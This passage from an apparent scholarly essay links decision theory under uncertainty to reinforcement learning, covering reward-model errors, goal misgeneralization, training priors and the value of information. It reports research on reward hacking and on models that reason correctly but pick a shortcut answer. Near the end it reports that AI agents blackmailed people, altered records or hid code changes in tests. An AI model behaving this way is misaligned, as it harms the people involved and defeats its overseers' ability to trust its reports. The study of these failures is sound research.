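The same thing can happen when a network supplies the reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward can have a low prediction error and still lead to high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the trained policy's. Suppose one record in a thousand concerns drug D, and a network values every other drug correctly but puts D at 95. Its average squared error is only $55^2/1000 \approx 3$, yet a program that maximizes the network's estimates will prescribe D to everyone, with a regret of 40. The general reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is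 that optimization changes the mix of cases the network has to score.

A learned model of the environment has the same weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. A model that ranks D above B is therefore exploitable, even if it is accurate about everything else.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. The model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Training with this reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9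 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Checking only the reward model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would not have revealed the problem. This case differs from drug D in one respect. The robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training, so the fault lay in how the reward model scored a familiar mistake.

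Policy gradient training can only reinforce what the policy actually does, which gives it some protection against errors about untried actions that Q-learning's maximum lacks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that misjudging an output has a negligible effect if the initial policy almost never produces it. Scoring mediocre outputs too low can even speed up learning, because policies can get stuck on them for a long time.

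In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic as the reward. They trained the critic to predict whether a language model's answers to mathematical problems would be correct, then froze it and trained the model on its scores. The critic's errors therefore became part of what the model learned to maximize, whereas they average out when training only subtracts a critic's values from complete returns.

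Li and colleagues found that a critic can rank answers well without giving accurate probabilities. From one checkpoint to a later one, the chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one rose from 92.3% to 93.0%. But more than half of the later checkpoint's scores were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities. Among answers scoring above a fixed cutoff, the share that was correct fell from 80% to 54%.

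The critic also scored longer answers lower than shorter ones to the same problem, even when both were correct or both were wrong. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. At first the average score overestimated the true success rate by 0.19, and this gap grew to 0.70. After the researchers partly corrected for length, the model reached 29.2% on a competition benchmark, versus a peak of 25.0% for training on real answers. It then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%, as its answers grew too long to finish.

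They corrected the score for length and reduced it to a pass or a fail, so a higher score brings no extra reward once an answer passes. Models trained this way remained stable for more than 300 steps, and one averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for training on real answers. The critic still became more lenient over time. By step 300, the share of answers it passed was about 5 points higher than the share that were correct.

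### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A more direct remedy is to subtract an amount that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the rule as

$$\arg\max_a\ \big[\,\hat Q(a) - k\,U(a)\,\big]$$

where $U(a)$ measures the uncertainty about action $a$ and $k$ sets how much it counts. Suppose the penalty is 30 for drug D and nothing for B, which thousands of patients have taken. D falls to 65, B stays at 80, and the program prescribes B. Any penalty above 15 would have been enough. Online learners often add the same term instead. D would then score 125, and the program would try it and discover its mistake.

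The penalty improves the decision but may not correct the estimate. It lowers the estimated value of D from 95 to 65, which is closer to the drug's true value of 40. If D were really worth 100, the same penalty would make the estimate worse, and patients would lose 20 by getting B instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that pessimistic methods avoid little-known options even when they may be very good.

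A true correction can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Suppose Jill knows that experimental drugs are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the network's estimates for untried drugs have a typical error of 40. The formula for the posterior mean then gives the network's estimate a weight of $20^2/(20^2+40^2) = 0.2$:

| Network's estimate | Posterior mean | Estimate minus 30 |
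|---|---|---|
| 95 | 59 | 65 |
| 20 | 44 | −10 |

For a drug with an estimate of 95, the two methods nearly agree, and both favour B. But if the estimate were 20 and the only alternative were no treatment, worth 0, a doctor using the posterior mean would prescribe the drug and one using the penalty would not. Pessimism can therefore look like a correction when it lowers a suspiciously high estimate, but in other cases it is a different decision rule from using the posterior mean.

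Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, state the difference formally. Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the environment is $m$. A conservative method and a Bayesian one maximize, respectively,

$$\min_{m} J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{m}\,[\,J(\pi,m)\,]$$

The minimum is the lowest value across all environments compatible with the data, while the average weights the value in each environment by its posterior probability. Only the average is an expected value, so only it fits expectable consequentialism.

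In a simple test, an agent chose repeatedly between an option that gave a reward half the time and one that never appeared in its data. An agent with a large enough penalty on unfamiliar options always chose the familiar one. The Bayesian agent briefly tried the unfamiliar option and kept whichever was better. It did slightly worse when the unfamiliar option was bad and much better when it was good. On 33 standard datasets, Ni and colleagues' Bayesian method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. It controls overestimates by simulating up to several hundred steps before it relies on a value estimate. At a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate used after 512 steps is weighted by about 0.6%. An agent can therefore avoid severe overestimates without adopting a cautious rule.

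### Evidence that supports no single probability

Ni and colleagues call the Bayesian objective *ambiguity-neutral*, citing a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. One of Ellsberg's examples is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above one third. These people are *ambiguity averse*, meaning they avoid bets with unknown odds. Risk aversion, by contrast, applies even when the odds are known.

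Some philosophers think that thin evidence supports only a range of probabilities, called an *imprecise probability*. Suppose Jill's evidence about drug D shows only that it cures between 20% and 90% of patients. Its expected value is therefore between 20 and 90. Under a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value, D scores 20, so Jill should prescribe B. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for some probability in the range. It allows both B and D, since D is best if it cures more than 80% of patients.

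The cautious rule can lead people to turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga made this point in 2010 with a pair of bets. Suppose one bet pays $15 if D cures the next patient and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet has the opposite payoffs. If the probability of a cure could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, the worst expected value is −$5 for the first bet and −$7.50 for the second. Someone who applies the rule to each bet separately will reject both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that anyone who knows both bets are coming should evaluate them together.

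The standard version of expectable consequentialism needs a single probability, but the evidence may support only a range. Its defenders can insist that one probability is always the most reasonable, or they can adopt one of the other rules. If they rank acts by their lowest expected value across that range, they no longer simply maximize expected value, and their view becomes much closer to pessimistic reinforcement learning.

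### What drug D is worth on almost no evidence

The expectable value of drug D depends on the background evidence, such as how similar drugs performed or how reliable the network's past guesses were. The figures above for experimental drugs put it at 59. The estimate of 95 is only one weak piece of that evidence.

With no background evidence, Jill might treat every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely, for an average of 50. But she could just as well treat every rate of absorption from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If D's value is 100 times the square of that rate, the average is about 33. Her evidence doesn't favour either assumption. She doesn't need to choose between them if B is worth 80, because that is more than D's average on either. If B were worth only 40, her choice of drug would depend on which assumption she made.

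A network with a single output can give a value estimate but cannot show how much data produced it. If drug E has averaged 95 across 10,000 patients, it gets the same estimate as D. On the evidence, it is right to prescribe E and wrong to prescribe D, but a program that receives only the two outputs cannot penalize D without also penalizing E.

The clinic's records do distinguish the drugs, since they show that nobody has taken D. A program can use this information by counting similar cases, or by training several networks and measuring how much their estimates differ. In Ni and colleagues' test, the difference was about ten times larger for the option with no data. But networks trained on the same records can also share the same error. In one case, even the lowest of 20 estimates was far too high. Conservative Q-learning changes the value estimate itself, so it can prevent the bad prescription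 without making the estimate more informative.

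## When the training distribution is not what the agent has reason to believe

Nobody had ever taken drug D, so the network had to guess its value. But even after learning exactly what drugs A, B and C do for each type of patient, a program may prescribe the wrong one if the mix of patients in training differed from the mix it now has reason to expect.

### Three distributions

Let $m$ stand for a kind of situation, such as a patient's type, and let $J_m(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that situation. Training maximizes

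$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \sum_m P_{\text{train}}(m)\,J_m(\pi)$$

where $P_{\text{train}}(m)$ is the share of training episodes in which $m$ occurs. Under expectable consequentialism, the weights are instead the probabilities that the agent's total evidence $E$ supports:

$$J_E(\pi) = \sum_m \Pr(m \mid E)\,J_m(\pi)$$

Neither set of weights has to match the actual mix of situations in *deployment*, when people put the trained program to use.

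If the two sets of weights are equal, every policy has the same expected return under both. Even if the weights differ, the same policy can have the highest expected return under both, as in Jill's case when the probability of type 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8 in each set.

Suppose Jill's program trained on equal numbers of each type of patient and then moves to a new clinic, where the records of thousands of past patients show that 95% were of type 1. On that evidence, drug A is worth 95, B is worth 80 and C is worth 5. A program that never learned to use such records will still prescribe B, and its patients will do worse by 15 on average than they would with A.

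The actual mix of patients can differ from what the records support:

| New clinic | Actual share of type 1 | Share the evidence supports | Best average results | Right on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 95% | 50% | A | B |
| Accurate records | 95% | 95% | A | A |
| Records with many types entered wrongly | 50% | 95% | B | A |

The program prescribes B in all three clinics. In the first, assuming that the training patients were a fair sample and nobody has other information, B is right on the evidence even though A would do better. In the third, the program gets the best results by ignoring evidence that should have led it to A.

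### The training distribution as a prior

Whether a program learns to use records depends on how the clinics in its training varied. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that have a memory and train on many tasks. Each episode starts with an empty memory and a randomly drawn task. The agent never observes which task it has, so it has to infer the task from what happens during the episode.

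They show that the best strategy for such training treats the training distribution as a *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner starts with before any evidence comes in. The reason is a matter of counting. Among all training episodes in which the agent has observed the same history $h$, the share that come from task $m$ is

$$P(m \mid h) = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(m)\,P(h \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} P_{\text{train}}(m')\,P(h \mid m')}$$

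This is Bayes' rule with $P_{\text{train}}$ as the prior. The agent chose its actions without knowing the task, so only its observations count towards $P(h \mid m)$. An action's average return after $h$ therefore weights each task by its posterior probability. A policy that maximizes average return acts as if it had calculated those probabilities, though it doesn't have to do so explicitly. Its parameters stay fixed while its memory changes.

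One of their examples is a network that predicts coin tosses. If every possible bias is equally common among the training coins, the best estimate of the probability of heads after $n$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, which is 4/5 after three heads in three tosses. A network trained only on fair coins would still predict 1/2.

Suppose each training episode takes place in a new clinic, whose share of type 1 patients is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the program receives the clinic's records. If 19 of 20 past patients were type 1, then by the same arithmetic the next one has a probability of 20/22, or 91%, of being type 1, and the best policy prescribes A. But if every training clinic had exactly equal numbers of the two types, the records never helped predict the next patient's type, and the best policy for that training ignores them. The prior implicit in that policy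 assigns zero probability to a clinic where 95% of patients are type 1, and no number of records can raise it.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. All were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the *Bayes-optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected return under the posterior. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal states also largely matched those of the Bayes-optimal agents, though the researchers suspect the networks sometimes distinguished histories that a Bayes-optimal agent would treat as equivalent, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

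The result holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also stresses. Mikulik and colleagues note that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. The theory makes no prediction for inputs that never occurred in training, where behaviour depends on how the network generalizes.

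Even an agent that meets both conditions has no special response to a situation outside its training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that such agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". It changes the training procedure to produce agents that respond to risk and ambiguity, and so do not simply maximize expected return.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite tests in which the models' predictions often violated conditions that Bayesian updating should satisfy. They propose leaving the language model unchanged and adding a separate controller that keeps and updates explicit probabilities. For Jill, the controller would track the probability of type 1 and switch to A once it exceeded 80%. But the controller's assumptions can also be wrong. For example, it might treat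 two copies of the same record as independent evidence.

### The zookeeper and the map

The training average can mislead even when training and deployment situations come from the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so following the map has the higher return in training. If it then reads only 85% of new maps correctly, peeking would have succeeded 10 percentage points more often.

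The map contains everything the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is whatever the training data leave uncertain. Each episode draws an environment from the posterior given the training data $D$, and the agent cannot observe which one it got. The expected return of a policy in this process is

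$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\,[\,J_m(\pi)\,]$$

They prove that $J_{\text{po}}$ equals the policy's expected return at test time if the true environment is drawn from the prior. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the result depends mainly on that assumption. When the training data are the agent's only evidence, $J_{\text{po}}$ is the same as $J_E$, and an agent that maximizes it does what expectable consequentialism requires, provided that the reward and the prior are sound. Standard training maximizes a different quantity, the average return over the training situations.

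Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a guessing task. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on 10,000 pictures. When it was wrong about a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong guess. This habit did not reduce its return in training, because the agent had learned the right answer to every training picture.

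Two alternatives had the same training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. Repeating a wrong guess then lowers the return by an average of 2 per picture, while a process of elimination lowers it by an average of at most 0.9, since it can be wrong no more than nine times on any picture.

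An agent needs memory to work through the categories. Without it, the best agent guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square root of each category's posterior probability. If a picture is 80% likely to show a shirt and 20% likely to show a coat, the agent should guess "shirt" two thirds of the time. It will then make 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it guesses "shirt" 80% of the time and 4 if it always guesses "shirt".

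Another of their proofs closely matches Jill's choice of drug B. In it, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. Each of the first two actions averages −0.5, so the best policy without a memory always takes the third, even though that action is not the best one in either environment. An agent with a memory could do better by trying an action and learning from the result, but Jill makes only one choice per patient.

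They also show that a policy can be best in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 in 99% of the environments and loses 199 in the rest, while the alternative always earns 0. Always taking the action averages −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

Ghosh and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice using Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of a game and tested them on the full range of levels. Their method, LEEP, draws four overlapping samples of the training levels and trains a policy on each. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy, which still allows any action that at least one of the four favours. The four policies together used the same amount of experience as a single policy trained with PPO.

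LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of the four games tested and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on, until it did worse than a random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, but not by as much.

These experiments support the claim that an agent does better when it accounts for what its training data leave uncertain, but they don't show that LEEP finds the Bayes-optimal policy. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation because four samples of the training levels are a poor substitute for a full posterior.

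### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Some agents remain skilful in new situations but use their skills for something other than what earned reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this behaviour, called *goal misgeneralization*. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

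Their definition requires the agent to earn little reward while acting as if it were pursuing some other goal. They test for goal pursuit by checking whether the agent's movements fit it better than they fit a fixed routine. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports that policies with poor scores could still pursue a substitute goal capably.

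The CoinRun critic made a different mistake from the policy, which simply moved right. The critic had learned to give high values to positions next to the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to those values. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic valued the position just before the wall more highly.

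The training data did not determine whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*. An agent that took both possibilities seriously would collect a coin on its way, because collecting it and then continuing to the end earns the reward on either hypothesis, while skipping it earns the reward on only one. Despite the ambiguity, then, skipping the coin is wrong on the evidence unless the detour is dangerous, for the same reason that gambling on drug A is wrong.

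Which goal an agent learns depends on more than the data. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then gave them a choice between two objects in 276 test environments. They found that shape generally mattered more than colour.

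The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on two goals, one after the other, kept some of their attraction to the first, and when the goals shared a feature, reversing the order could greatly change their final preferences. A Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion in either order if the order of the evidence is irrelevant. An ideal reasoner might have grounds to give the more recent goal extra weight, but these agents kept some attraction to the earlier one.

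### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a language-model version of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. One small model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model got 67% right when trained with varied answer positions.

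Some models worked out the correct answer in writing and then chose A. In one model, an AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of problems. A simpler check, based on the final number in the reasoning, found this in 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In such cases, the problem contains decisive evidence against A. If the written reasoning reflects what the model believes, choosing A is wrong by the belief-relative standard as well as the evidence-relative one.

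Larger models from the same family mostly avoided the shortcut. Size alone does not explain this, because a model from another family used the shortcut despite being larger than one of the models that avoided it.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. The model learned to imitate Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

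The training objective included only the reward on questions labelled A, so it didn't penalize this. The researchers planted the two characters themselves, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises naturally.

The AI company Anthropic has described a less artificial case, in which its Claude 4 models and others sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail in tests that gave them tools and some independence. Anthropic now thinks gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, and in the new setting the models fell back on tendencies from their earlier training on text.

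*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

### Whose evidence counts

Calling these failures wrong on the evidence raises the question of whose evidence that is. Suppose Jill's new clinic has just transferred most of its type 1 patients to another hospital, so that only 10% of the remaining patients are of type 1. The designers know this, but nothing in the program's input mentions it. Each answer to the question now leads to a different drug:

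| Evidence that counts | Probability of type 1 | Right drug |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | 50% | B |
| The training data and the present input | 95% | A |
| Everything the designers know | 10% | C |

Counting only the training data is too lenient, because any policy that was optimal for its training would then be right, however unusual the training patients were and whatever the new records showed. The 50% training frequency may not even be evidence of how common each type is, since the designers may have chosen equal numbers to give the program enough practice with both.

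Judging the program by everything its designers know sets too high a standard. The program had no way to get information about the transfer, just as Don, in the Stanford encyclopedia's example, had no way to know that rotten meat makes people ill. But the designers are agents too, and installing the program is one of their acts. Their evidence supports updating the program's input first, so installing it without the update is wrong, even if the program then does the best it can with the information it has.

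That leaves the training data together with the present input, which seems the best choice for judging the program's own prescriptions. But it doesn't settle which prescription is right when the program can't use its input. If the records list past patients in a familiar form, the program resembles the householder who was holding the pamphlet but hadn't read it, and A is the right prescription. If the records use codes that nothing in its training could have explained, the program is closer to Don, and B may be right.

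An account of a language model's training data must include every stage of training. Anthropic trained models on different specifications, which are statements of the values a model should have, and then gave them identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model extended those preferences to other subjects, including art and politics, in line with its specification. Someone who looked only at the cheese examples could not explain why the models differed.

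### Broader training

The obvious remedy is to train on a wider mix of situations, which can work well. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

A little variety among the training clinics can also be enough for an ideal learner in Jill's case to learn from a new clinic's records. Suppose 98% of training clinics have equal numbers of each patient type, and in the other 2% the share of type 1 patients is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If 19 of the 20 patients in a new clinic's records were of type 1, the probability that the clinic is one of the unusual ones rises from 2% to 98%. The next patient then has about a 90% chance of being type 1, so A is the right prescription.

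A real program may not learn to use the records. In an unusual clinic with plenty of records, choosing the best drug gives an average return of 84, compared with 80 for always prescribing B. But only 2% of clinics are unusual, so learning to read records raises the average training return by just 0.08, and training could easily fail to produce such a small improvement.

Variety also helps only if it separates the intended goal from its substitutes. The CoinRun levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach cheese in a maze kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Designers therefore must anticipate which features to vary. Ortega and colleagues note that no adequate theory yet explains which features of the training tasks would produce a desired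 ability.

Further training to correct a shortcut can leave part of it in place. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the correct answers in random positions. Some recovered on mathematics, but one small model, in two of its runs, still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a wider search through simulated deployments found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

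Developers cannot remove some differences between training and deployment. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that responds to questions differently depending on the year they are labelled with. Training it on questions labelled 2025 improved its answers to those questions but not to ones labelled 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. This model was artificial too, but no developer can train on tasks from future years.

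A broader mix of training clinics can also be worse than a narrow one. A program trained on clinics where every share of type 1 is equally likely should switch to drug A if the first four patients in the records are all of type 1. In a clinic with equal numbers of each type, that happens by chance one time in 16, and prescribing A there leaves patients worse off by 30 on average. The designers therefore need evidence about future clinics to decide how common unusual ones should be in training.

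## Gathering evidence before acting

An agent that is unsure what to do can sometimes find out more first. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a householder refuses to give to Tuberculosis Aid and leaves its pamphlet unopened. The example suggests that expectable consequentialism doesn't require finding out more, but opening the pamphlet is itself an act, so the theory has to rank it alongside giving and refusing.

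### The unread pamphlet

Suppose a gift does 10 units of good if the group is honest and 50 units of harm if it isn't. Reading the pamphlet costs 1 and settles the question. Before reading, the householder's evidence makes it 80% likely that the group is honest:

- Giving at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$.
- Refusing at once is worth 0.
- Reading first, and giving only if the group is honest, is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$.

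So refusing without reading is wrong, and a duty to investigate follows from the theory with nothing added.

This works only if the contents of the pamphlet don't count as evidence until somebody reads them. The encyclopedia does count them, because a reasonable estimate would have included a glance at the pamphlet. Giving is then expectably harmful, and refusing at once scores 1 more than reading first. A theorist has to choose one way of counting, and treating the glance as a separate act seems better because it also determines how much checking is worthwhile. Bob could have checked his children's hamburger with almost no effort, so feeding it to them unchecked was wrong.

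The duty also depends on what the householder would do after reading. Someone who would refuse whatever the pamphlet said gains nothing by opening it, so refusing at once is right again. This is a version of the Professor Procrastinate problem. If the theory takes the agent's future conduct as given, an agent who doesn't care has no duty to find out. In *You Oughta Know*, Licon (2025) describes the opposite character, Winston, who throws away pamphlets about meat because he suspects they would persuade him to stop eating it, and argues that such people ought to acquire the knowledge they are avoiding. Expectable consequentialism has an awkward result if it gives Winston a duty to read but not the indifferent householder.

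Other moral theories can also derive a duty to investigate from the duties that investigating helps people fulfil. In *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, Pongiglione (2021) gives the example of the duty to check behind a car before reversing, which derives from the duty not to harm anyone. The philosopher Holly Smith has argued that duty-based theories tied to the agent's beliefs can't explain such cases. Her example is Claire, a manager who must lay off either Max or Mina. Justice favours laying off the less productive one. Claire doesn't know which that is, so she should lay off Max, the more recent hire. Investigating would give her a new duty to lay off whoever turned out to be less productive. Smith holds that fulfilling a duty one has created adds no positive value, so Claire gains nothing by investigating.

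Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, replies that an informed layoff comes closer to the ideal of justice. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, answers more simply while granting Smith's assumption. If laying off the wrong person is worth −1 and the right person 0, acting in ignorance has an expected value of about −0.5. An investigation that is 99% accurate raises it to about −0.01. Claire needs only rough probabilities to make this comparison, not a belief about who is less productive.

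### A test that costs 5

Suppose Jill can run a test that reveals the patient's type, but the discomfort and delay reduce the value of the outcome by 5. She can then prescribe whichever of A and C works, for a total of 95. Without the test, the best she can do is 80 with drug B, so under expectable consequentialism she should run it. Under plain consequentialism the test is wrong for every patient, because prescribing the right drug immediately would be worth 100.

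The *value of information* is the gain from being able to choose after seeing a result $o$, before subtracting the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[V \mid a]$$

For Jill's test this is $100 - 80 = 20$, so she should run it at any cost below 20. Less accurate tests are worth less:

| Accuracy of the test | Best drug afterwards | Expected value before the cost | Value of information |
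|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A or C | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | A or C | 90 | 10 |
| 70% | B | 80 | 0 |

The 70% test would teach Jill something about the patient, but she would prescribe B whatever it showed. It isn't worth paying 5 for.

The value of information is never negative for someone who maximizes expected value with sound probabilities, since they can act as they would have without it. Lee-Stronach cites a 1967 paper by I. J. Good as the classic source for such calculations. The gain is real because it comes from correct posterior means, unlike the overestimate in the optimizer's curse.

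If Jill skips the test and the laboratory then closes, prescribing B is right. Her mistake was the earlier omission.

### Beliefs as part of the state

A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* extends this reasoning to any number of steps. Its state has two parts: the ordinary state $s$, and the agent's belief $b$ about which environment it is in. Every observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The highest achievable value is

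$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid s,b,a)\, V(s',b') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward given the belief, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the state and belief after observing $o$. The epistemic POMDP has the same structure.

In Jill's case, $b$ is the probability that the patient is of type 1. The test has an immediate reward of −5 and cures nobody. All its value comes from the second term, because the belief moves to 1 or 0 and each is worth 100. Without discounting,

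$$V(b) = \max\{\,100b,\ \ 80,\ \ 100(1-b),\ \ -5 + 100\,\}$$

Jill should therefore test unless one type is already more than 95% likely.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what an ideal agent could expect from its current state if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its learning has added. After Jill's test, the value of opportunity is 80 and the value of information is 20, if she can't repeat the test. In the paper's example, an agent that watches television may learn a lot, but the value of that information is zero if it can't lead to a higher return.

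Information from one patient can also help others. Suppose that a new drug, F, is worth either 40 to every patient or 100 to every patient. The evidence supports both possibilities equally, and one patient's result would show which is true. F has an expected value of 70, so a doctor with a single patient should prescribe B, but a doctor with ten patients should try F on the first. That patient does worse by 10 on average, but each of the other nine can expect 90 instead of 80, because they will get F if it is worth 100 and B if it is worth 40. The expected total rises from 800 to 880.

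### Random exploration and inquiry

Reinforcement learning programs also try things in order to learn, usually in a cruder way. The agent on the cliff took random steps regardless of what it already knew. Such steps produce data for adjusting the agent's estimates, which helps it in later episodes but rarely in the current one.

When a finished program orders a blood test to learn about the patient it is treating, it makes the kind of inquiry Jill makes. Prescribing drug C at random during training is not that kind of inquiry, because it teaches the network about the drug rather than the patient. It is better judged as part of the designers' decision to train the program, and in a simulation it harms nobody. On real patients, choosing at random among A, B and C gives an average result 20 lower than prescribing B, even once the program has nothing left to learn about the three drugs.

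### BARL: finding the answer by elimination

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive framework to explain why a language model might benefit from going back and trying a different approach to a problem. The main example is a branching tree with four possible answers, each equally likely to be correct. Reaching the correct one earns 1 and ends the episode. They calculate that a fixed policy, which responds only to its current position, has an expected return of at most 1/4. An adaptive policy tries one answer, rules it out if it earns nothing, and returns to the start to try another. It always succeeds eventually, so its expected return is 1. Each further level of branching doubles the number of answers and halves the fixed policy's return.

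The comparison is uneven because the adaptive policy may need four attempts, while the figure of 1/4 allows the fixed policy only one. A fixed policy that chose branches at random and returned to the start after each failure would succeed within four attempts with probability $1 - (3/4)^4$, or about 68%. With many possible answers and as many attempts as answers, it would still succeed about 63% of the time. Remembering past failures helps, but the gap is exponential only if the fixed policy cannot retry.

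The argument also assumes that the agent finds out an answer was wrong by getting a reward of zero. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are unavailable at test time, so a trained model working on a new mathematical problem has to judge from its own reasoning whether an approach has failed.

Their training method, BARL, has the model write five solutions to each problem. The answers it reaches, together with the true answer, become the hypotheses. At step $t$, hypothesis $i$ has the weight

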